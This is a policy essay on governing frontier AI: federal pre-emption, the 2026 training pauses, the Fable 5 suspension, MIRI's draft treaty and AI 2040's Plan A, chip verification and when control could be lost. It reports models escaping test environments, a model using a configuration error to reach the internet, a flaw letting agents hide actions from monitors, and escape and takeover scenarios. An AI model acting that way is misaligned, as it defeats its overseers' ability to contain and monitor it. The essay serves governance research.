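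California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Another California bill, SB 813, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return. These bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature could, but they would depend on fees from the companies they certify and might compete for business by being lenient.

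Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considers onerous.

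A president can't repeal a state law by order, but pressure can still change what states do. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new law dropped important testing requirements. In Utah, a Republican bill much like SB 53 passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

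Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has proposed turning it into a minimum standard that would leave stricter state laws in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, and President Trump could veto the bill.

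Technology companies have a reasonable case for one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued in a debate that inconsistent rules cost small companies most and may lead some to withdraw from the strictest states. Fiefia replied that a proposed three-year freeze on state laws would stop states from responding to new risks, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over three years, the compute needed for a capability would fall 27-fold if *a* is 3, and a thousandfold if it is 10. A single federal rule could be an improvement if an agency could revise it, but a fixed threshold of 10^26 would already exclude Kimi K2.5.

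In the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to computer systems, and to have internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee check that the controls work. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to appoint the internal team and external auditor by 31 December and to aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the companies publish the audits, outsiders will be able to see whether they kept to the accord. Missing these deadlines would not break any law, although the FTC might treat a company's false public claim about its safety controls as deception.

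### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped part of its frontier training in 2026. In August it suspended some training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused part of its training again, for 11 days, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

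These pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training at short notice and restart it later, which answers one practical objection to a halt. Both companies accepted the delay while their competitors continued. But the companies decided what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to resume, and outsiders mostly had to rely on what the companies told them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

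The pauses therefore give little evidence about whether a government could force an unwilling company to stop. The closest test came in June 2026, three days after the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, when a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's citizenship in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

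The government kept pace with the technology in this case. It could act quickly because it used existing national-security powers and because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Those powers would not have helped, however quickly the government used them, if Anthropic had released the weights. The directive restricted access to the models but not training, and a company able to verify citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

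Acting quickly had a drawback, because the evidence was disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted tester had found a real weakness and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A court or an independent agency would have needed more than 90 minutes to weigh these accounts.

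The EU's powers would not stop training everywhere either. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, which would be expensive for its developer, but a company willing to give up its European customers could continue to train elsewhere. One proposal now before the new US Congress, from a group of business leaders called Leadership Now Project, would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but it too would not apply to training.

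### How governments could lose the will to regulate

Governments can also lose control of AI even if they keep the legal powers and technical means to regulate it. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) judged in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that political feasibility, not technology, was the main limit on new rules for compute. Economic dependence and lobbying could make such rules less feasible.

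Hospitals, banks and software companies become more dependent on AI as they build their work around it. If a regulator withdraws a model they use, they have to find a replacement or stop the work. The people affected blame the regulator at once, while the harm the withdrawal prevented stays invisible. Anthropic made a version of this argument when Fable 5 had been public for only three days, objecting to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

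A limit on new training would disrupt users less, because existing models would keep running. The immediate losses would fall on investors, because share prices depend on expected growth. Pension funds and the wider stock market are exposed too. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026. President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did. Their reasons are not public, but a ban on frontier training would probably cost Nvidia's shareholders far more than one resignation and put much more pressure on a government.

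Lobbying can change how officials use a power without removing that power. Huang lobbied the Trump administration for months before it agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department, which could have refused the licences, had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is more than Juniewicz's median estimate for smuggled chips, although none of the approved chips had shipped by then.

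The 2026 elections showed that political donors don't always get the policy they want. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two groups funded largely by the AI industry. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. Public First, which wants stricter rules and counts Anthropic among its backers, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The best-known contest between the groups was the New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

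Public opinion was moving the other way. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas and Ohio who won by campaigning against data centres. Such opposition may not translate into support for limits on dangerous models, since a voter who objects to a data centre's electricity use may have no view on training thresholds. But it suggests that the will to regulate can grow as AI becomes more visible, at least while people notice its harms more than its benefits. Barnett graded companies' influence as reversible, which is consistent with the election results, and dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The elections provide less evidence about dependence, because voters have not yet had to choose between a rule and a service they rely on.

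### AI that does the work of compliance

The progress that makes AI more dangerous could also make it cheaper to regulate. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that future systems will do much of the work that rules require of companies. They could test other models for weaknesses, compile safety reports, watch for incidents and answer regulators' questions. If so, small companies would benefit most because they find compliance hardest to afford.

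The paper proposes that legislatures write "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a duty starts only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Its example is a law against exporting a model's weights without permission if the model cost more than $10 million in compute to train and makes it substantially easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the government found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. Legislators could pass the law years before anyone could comply with it cheaply, which would deal with part of the pacing problem because the political argument would be over before the rule was needed.

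A 1% error rate may still be too high when the harm is irreversible. If the tool tests 100 dangerous models and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of clearing at least one. The regulator would also have trouble confirming the 1% rate, because it would need a set of models whose danger it already knew. Human experts would have to judge how dangerous those models are, and evaluations of this kind now rely heavily on such experts.

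The paper acknowledges other limits. Software agents can't guard a data centre, some tests need people, and no tool can shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer releases weights. A trigger could also come too late if the dangerous capability arrives before the tool that detects it. A government could reduce that risk by adding a fixed date after which the law applies anyway, but companies would then face higher costs if the tool weren't ready.

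Regulators could also automate their own work, which would help an office of 36 people read the answers from dozens of companies. But a company's agents could give a regulator's system false information, and the office may have to buy that system from one of the companies it supervises. The paper recommends competing suppliers and tools that resist manipulation. The flaw that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring suggests that such tools will be hard to build, even for a developer with full access to its own machines.

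## International plans to keep control possible

A national law can stop training runs only within that country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Two groups have written detailed plans for a global agreement. Both plans begin with finding the world's AI chips, but they differ on what should happen to AI research afterwards.

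### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Barnett and their colleagues at MIRI want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form its first Executive Council. A technical body would run the checks, and the rules for new training runs would depend on their size.

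| Size of training run | Rule | A model of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | GPT-2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run | gpt-oss-20b |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-R1 |

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the ban would allow. The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute that triggers California's reporting duties, an amount that about 80 H100s could reach in a year. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. The coalition could change both thresholds later.

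Owners would also have to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would pass the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks, so its owner could easily break the monitoring rule. The same cluster would take almost five years to reach the banned level. Registration therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the monitoring rule.

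Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from insiders. Monitors at the registered sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans on states that didn't join and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

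### Why the draft also limits research

Without limits on research, the ban on large training runs would start to weaken immediately. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's central estimate, the effective compute of a permitted 10^24 FLOP run doubles about every three and a half months. The table shows how long the ban would block a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today, for different rates of progress.

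| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Threefold | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 17 | 21 |
| 1.1-fold | 72 | 89 |

A halt of several decades is possible only if algorithmic progress almost stops. The coalition could lower the ban's compute threshold as methods improved, but only to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, because unregistered clusters could exceed a lower threshold within a year. Lowering it that far would extend the halt by less than nine months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, or by about a year and a half if they improve threefold. The shortage of compute would slow research somewhat, but Barnett's count of past improvements suggests that researchers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s.

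The draft therefore prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence, such as work on better training methods. It also prohibits research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as finding a way to train efficiently across thousands of home computers, even if this made no model more capable.

Officials can't count ideas the way they can count chips, so Scher and colleagues rely on several indirect checks, including interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports. As Barnett argued, relatively few people can advance the frontier, so officials could keep track of them. A state running a large secret programme would also have to trust everyone in it to keep quiet. Monitoring chips would help too, because researchers have to test most new methods at a fairly large scale before they can rely on them.

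A small programme would be much harder to find. Some past improvements took almost no computation, so a few researchers with ordinary computers might make similar ones without monitors noticing. If AI systems did the research, monitors would have no human researchers to interview. Scher and colleagues therefore want the agreement in place before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research.

### Plan A and its rising ceiling

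*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal that slows AI development but does not halt it for decades. The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents its plan, called Plan A, as a year-by-year story, and recommends it rather than predicting it. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

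According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the plan, the deal begins in 2029 with public declarations by companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company that owns more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents at that date. All new training stops during that year while each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that the centres are running only existing models.

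Training then resumes under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. They start moving cautiously towards superintelligence only in 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments could find 98.5% of chips. Hamamoto points out that the plan's main text instead has each side confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a colleague's median estimate that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute to a secret project. The supplement behind this estimate, quoted in a comment under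 *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%.

These are small shares of a very large total. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the world has about 280 million of them when the deal begins, and 0.5% of that is 1.4 million. That is more than twice Juniewicz's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, 1.4 million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks.

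Plan A would therefore not prevent a determined state from secretly training a model like today's best. It relies on the secret project staying far behind the legal ones. Plan A assumes that compute will drive most progress, and the secret project would have very little of it. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI research and a decisive military advantage. This delay protects the public only if the serious dangers begin well above today's frontier, and a secret model might help a state with a biological weapon sooner than that.

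### Publishing research or forbidding it

Scher and colleagues would forbid work on better AI algorithms, whereas Plan A would make almost all AI research public so that rival companies, governments and outside experts could spot unsafe methods. Publication would also let companies in many countries catch up, which is meant to keep a few companies or officials from gaining too much power.

A secret project could read the published research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that under full transparency, 38% of all progress in capabilities would leak in a form a secret project could use. The leak would fall to 24% if only selected auditors saw the research and passed on what mattered for safety. It would fall to 7% if the auditors and researchers worked in isolation and told outsiders almost nothing, but then the public would have almost none of the information it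 needed to judge whether the rules were safe.

Plan A would get most new capability from larger training runs instead of better methods, because governments can guard a data centre and switch it off but can't recall a published algorithm. The plan's safety regulations would also slow algorithmic progress, and companies would have less reason to invent better methods if competitors could copy them at once. The plan would not put researchers under surveillance.

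In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that this leaves the main danger in place, because researchers could still discover and publish a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The critic wanted security clearances for advanced researchers and penalties for sharing new methods. The critic also pointed out that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. A co-author of the plan replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

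Another participant asked what would happen if Chinese and American officials worked in each other's laboratories and discovered such a method together. Both governments would then know how to build superintelligence with little compute. Secrecy would keep the method from criminals and smaller states, but either of the two most powerful governments could cheat without the other noticing. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

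The critic's case depends on how likely such a discovery is. Another commenter thought it unlikely because about 90% of past algorithmic progress had depended on scale, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found. If that continues, published methods will help small hidden clusters much less than large legal projects. But if progress comes to depend less on scale, Plan A would give away the knowledge that MIRI's research limits are meant to suppress.

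### Could phones and laptops replace a data centre?

Neither plan would work if someone could do a large training run on untracked devices. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers, linked together. He argues that a government might be able to enlist that many, but not in secret. Small chips are also much less useful for training than their raw speed suggests, because they have little memory and exchange data slowly. The largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips.

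The plan's authors recognise that the supply of consumer devices may grow, especially if AGI causes an economic boom. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, they suggest two measures, which governments could also combine:

- A cap-and-trade system would limit the total number of devices and let manufacturers buy and sell permits to make them.
- Manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that nobody can use them to train AI, and the redesigned chips would be exempt from the cap.

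Alexander suggests that governments could perhaps skip these measures if no boom occurs. But he also says that, at current growth rates, consumer computing would double from its present level by the mid-2030s. Plan A would still be in force then, so it needs a workable answer even without a boom. Redesigning the chips could be difficult because training and running a model use much of the same arithmetic, and phone makers want their products to run AI.

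Better algorithms matter more than the number of devices. If the supply of devices doubled, a frontier run would take 2.5–5% of the world's devices instead of 5–10%. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would halve the share in under eight months. After about four years at that rate, or two years at a tenfold rate, 0.1% of today's devices would be enough to train a model as capable as today's best. That is several million machines, and criminals have hijacked that many before. More would be needed in practice, because most phones would still be poor at training. Even so, the 5–10% estimate will stay reassuring only if governments also slow algorithmic progress.

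Alexander accepts the general point. He writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no country could be sure that its rivals were keeping to a deal, since anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks the parties have a few decades before then. By the calculation above, a few decades is realistic for a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today only if progress slows to about 1.5-fold a year or less.

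### Would enforcement mean watching everyone's computers?

Many critics of Plan A said it would create a global surveillance state. Howard had already argued that a limit on training would eventually mean policing personal computers, because people could pool them.

Alexander replies that the rules would apply to a small industry. Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts about their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so nobody would come under the rules by accident. He compares the system to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and keep records while most people notice nothing. He guesses that the chip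 industry, now about as regulated as the average industry, would become more regulated than 95% of industries.

He also points out that BIS introduced several similar rules in January 2026, including checks on chip buyers' own customers and laboratory tests of every shipment, and that hardly anyone called them dystopian. This is a fair answer to people who object to Plan A but not to the export rules. But it doesn't show that either set of rules is harmless, and the export rules affect far fewer organisations than a worldwide register of data centres would.

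Alexander concedes that Plan A would take away one real freedom by banning companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search private computers for existing ones, and companies would have to publish their methods so that others with enough compute could build similar models. But he worries that a government might adopt the ban and ignore the publishing requirement, which would concentrate power.

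His defence is convincing for rules that cover large data centres, but weaker for MIRI's draft. At his price, 16 H100s cost $640,000, which many universities and small companies could afford. The draft would also have officials question scientists about their work, and Xanax regulation includes nothing like that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the present course creates more.

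Both plans would also become more intrusive as training got cheaper, because governments would have to inspect ever smaller owners. Alexander says that stopping technical progress altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He would rather use the slowdown to solve alignment, and end it before governments need such interventions. The surveillance objection is therefore much weaker against a ten-year agreement than against one meant to last for generations.

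### Would rival states accept inspectors?

An agreement also fails if China or the United States refuses to let the other check its data centres. Plan A suggests that China might accept checks because it shares American fears about AI and is behind, so it would benefit from enforced parity. The United States might be more reluctant. In one of the scenario's alternative branches, as Hamamoto describes it, talks collapse because the American government won't admit Chinese inspectors.

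Hostile states have sometimes accepted very intrusive checks under nuclear treaties. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and examined what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at a chip factory would have a similar job. Such treaties have not always lasted. Alexander notes that START and its successor, New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, held for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during tensions over Ukraine. New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew.

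A small amount of cheating also matters less with nuclear weapons than with AI. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so ten hidden ones would not have changed the balance. A small hidden AI project could matter far more if it found a much better training method. Inspectors of AI chips would have to count them and find out what they were computing, without learning the owner's commercial secrets.

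Researchers have made some progress on that problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report led by Ben Harack, finds that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. But it finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also considers compute suitable for checks, because frontier training uses so much of it and large-scale development is detectable.

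The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. In principle, they could build it from components already on sale, and confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The equipment has not been built yet, and its designers want critics to look for flaws in the design before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory.

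Alexander expects this general kind of equipment to take one or two years, while Ansari allows 5.5 to 8 years for new functions inside chips. Both estimates could be right, since equipment outside a chip doesn't have to wait for manufacturers to design and sell a new generation of chips. But inspectors would have to guard the buildings closely, because an owner who could bypass the equipment could hide a training run. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, so he has some stake in its success.

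Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and expects it to add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Kokotajlo thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that favours a deal, because a country's own AI systems might turn against it or help its leader become a dictator. A government that believed this would have reasons to slow down even if it didn't trust its rival. The argument would do little to persuade a government that thinks it can control its AI. Alexander also acknowledges that the scenario simply assumes wise and far-sighted American leaders.

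The plan is also vague about who would settle disputes, for instance if China wanted to raise the capability ceiling and the United States did not. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. For now, countries would have to negotiate each case. MIRI's Executive Council is more clearly defined, but it has two members and can deadlock.

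### Chips left over when a deal fails

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate of a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years, which is about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The estimate is a judgement based on few precedents, but the history of arms control suggests it is not too pessimistic.

A failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal, and the researcher Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A on these grounds. Companies would keep buying chips during the slowdown, but governments would stop them from using those chips for unrestricted research. If the limits collapsed, developers could suddenly use all the accumulated chips, which Davidson calls "dry tinder", to race each other.

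*Plan A by AI 2040*, a response to the scenario, quotes the scenario's proposal to limit the growth of compute and robot production to fourfold a year. Hamamoto reports that the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034 in the scenario, more than 200 times the 280 million implied for the start of the deal. If the race resumed then, governments would have even less time to react than they had before they signed, because it would begin with so much more hardware.

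The plan is to make this hardware easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each country's rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, the owner would destroy its chips as it left so the rival couldn't take them. Both sides would return to a smaller reserve agreed in advance, roughly in proportion to their strength before the deal. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. Alexander adds that the chips would eventually contain software that let either government stop them.

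The arrangement gives each side a reason not to attack, since an attacker would gain nothing and lose its own new chips. But it requires companies to put the world's most valuable equipment within reach of a foreign army. Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the most likely targets in a future crisis. The destruction has to work the first time, and a government that expected to win a renewed race might try to disable its own switches beforehand.

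Davidson's criticism suggests a simpler remedy: limit the number of chips and worry less about algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* lists this among the variants worth studying and says it might be easier to enforce. A commenter on the announcement estimated that heavy limits on the supply of compute alone could gain 15 to 30 years. That seems optimistic given Barnett's count of improvements that needed few chips. The variant leaves less hardware for a sudden race, but as algorithms improved, training would need less compute, and small hidden clusters could reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Plan A has the opposite weakness because it slows algorithmic progress but lets chips accumulate.

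MIRI's draft tries to restrain both training and algorithms, but it tracks new chips instead of banning their production, so a stockpile of chips could build up under it too. Plan A lists an indefinite halt of this kind among its alternatives and says it might even be better than the plan it proposes. Its case against a halt is that the halt would probably collapse within about a decade, and that alignment researchers would have learned less by then without more advanced systems to study. Scher and colleagues think alignment is too hard for anyone to risk building those systems. Which plan is better depends largely on how long an agreement can last and how hard alignment is, and nobody has good evidence on either.

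### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

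An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. Countries could use it without counting their chips or admitting inspectors. Officials who regularly discuss accidents could later compare how they detect them, and both plans need that kind of working contact. Kokotajlo compares the relationship he wants to the one in the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly while their governments kept spying on each other.

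He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, whereas Plan A starts with an international deal. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. According to Hamamoto's summary of his 30 September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he cited estimates that leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. Congress could impose such a limit without China's agreement, but it would gain only limited time because Chinese companies could continue their own research. Scher and colleagues expect them to close the present gap in about six months.

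## Before, at or after general AI

MIRI's draft and Plan A would both have governments agree on limits before anyone builds an AI that can take over AI research. Such an agreement could come too late because AGI arrives first, or because governments have already lost control in some other way. Which is more likely depends partly on what "losing control" means. The crossing point for AGI is the date when someone could train it on untracked compute. The crossing point for a less capable but still dangerous system could come years earlier. The point of no return could also come without any hidden training, for example if a copy of a company's AGI escapes.

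Few of the people who write about these risks say outright which event they expect first, but their assumptions usually imply an order.

### AGI first, hidden training later

Suppose the first AGI takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Nobody knows the real figure, and this one is 20 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. The run would occupy about 800,000 H100s for a year and draw about a gigawatt, excluding cooling. Only a few companies could do that, and a government could easily notice it.

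A hidden cluster of 16 H100s supplies about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the compute needed for AGI would have to fall 50,000-fold before the cluster's owner could train AGI. By the crossing-point formula, that takes about 10 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 6 years if it falls sixfold and 2.6 years if it falls 60-fold. If hidden clusters stay the same size, the first company to train AGI gets the same head start whether it does so in 2028 or 2045.

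Pilz and colleagues imply this order, because they expect the biggest spenders to reach each new capability before everyone else does. The gap would be longer if progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The hidden cluster would need almost 14 years to catch up at the 2.2-fold yearly improvement that Ho calculated for runs of 10^23 FLOP.

A state could follow much sooner, because the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that China might hide under Plan A could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in about seven months. A state with that much hardware would not have to wait for better algorithms, but it would still need to know how the leading company had built its model.

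The gap also shrinks if the company publishes or loses the weights. Open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by roughly half a year, so people might run AGI without permission long before anyone could train it in secret. Governments might keep control for ten years after AGI or only six months, depending largely on what developers do with the weights.

### AGI as the point of no return

Barnett's argument puts the point of no return at AGI or shortly before it, though he doesn't use AGI as his marker. A model that can do the work of AI researchers makes limits on training much less useful, and no company can prove to a rival state that it has deleted such a model. Developing one is among Barnett's fifteen pathways. In his table of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to this development, which can in turn lead directly to the model's release.

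In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, also links the point of no return to how fast AI advances. He thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass that point during 2027. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

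Barnett's argument is stronger for agreements between states than for control within one country. If a government acted against a newly trained AGI as quickly as the United States did against Fable 5, it might secure the servers before anyone copied the weights. But it could not prove to China that nobody had copied them, so China would have a reason to continue its own programme.

If AI research needs large experiments, AGI would make control much harder but would not end it immediately, because governments could still monitor the computing clusters where fast progress was possible.

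### Dangerous systems that spread before AGI

A system can be dangerous without being general. Suppose a model that can help a novice make a pathogen appears two years before AGI, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. By the time AGI arrives, the capability will have been impossible to withdraw for a year and a half. Secret training takes years longer than open release or theft, so it would probably come too late to have this effect before AGI.

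AI could also weaken the tools used to control it without being general. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, Mowshowitz reports that three US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. The details were still unclear when he wrote, but he warned that AI will break things in ways nobody had considered. If AI has found a way to weaken RSA without a quantum computer, chip checks that use the older signatures could become unreliable well before the 2030s. Mowshowitz adds that such surprises could be worse if American companies' closed models lacked a large lead.

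### Political failure before AGI

Before AGI arrives, governments could also lose the will to restrain AI. Besides dependence and lobbying, Barnett mentions a war between the United States and China, which would prevent talks and give both sides a reason to speed up AI development. An agreement would also become harder to reach if more countries developed advanced AI, or if fewer of them aligned with either country. AI companies might use their own systems to influence the public. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

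Barnett also expects that states might stockpile chips if they think a global ban is coming. This would increase untracked compute even if every government later signed the agreement, and might make rivals less willing to sign. Slow negotiations could therefore make a ban harder to enforce, although Barnett doesn't estimate how many chips states would hide.

### A cap that delays AGI until others can train it

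A limit on training could also move the crossing point to before AGI, but only under certain conditions. The table shows when different developers could train an AGI that would require 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods.

| Developer | Threefold yearly fall | Sixfold | Tenfold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
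| Legal, under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Hidden, with 6,600 H100s for a year | 4.4 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| Hidden, with 16 H100s for a year | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

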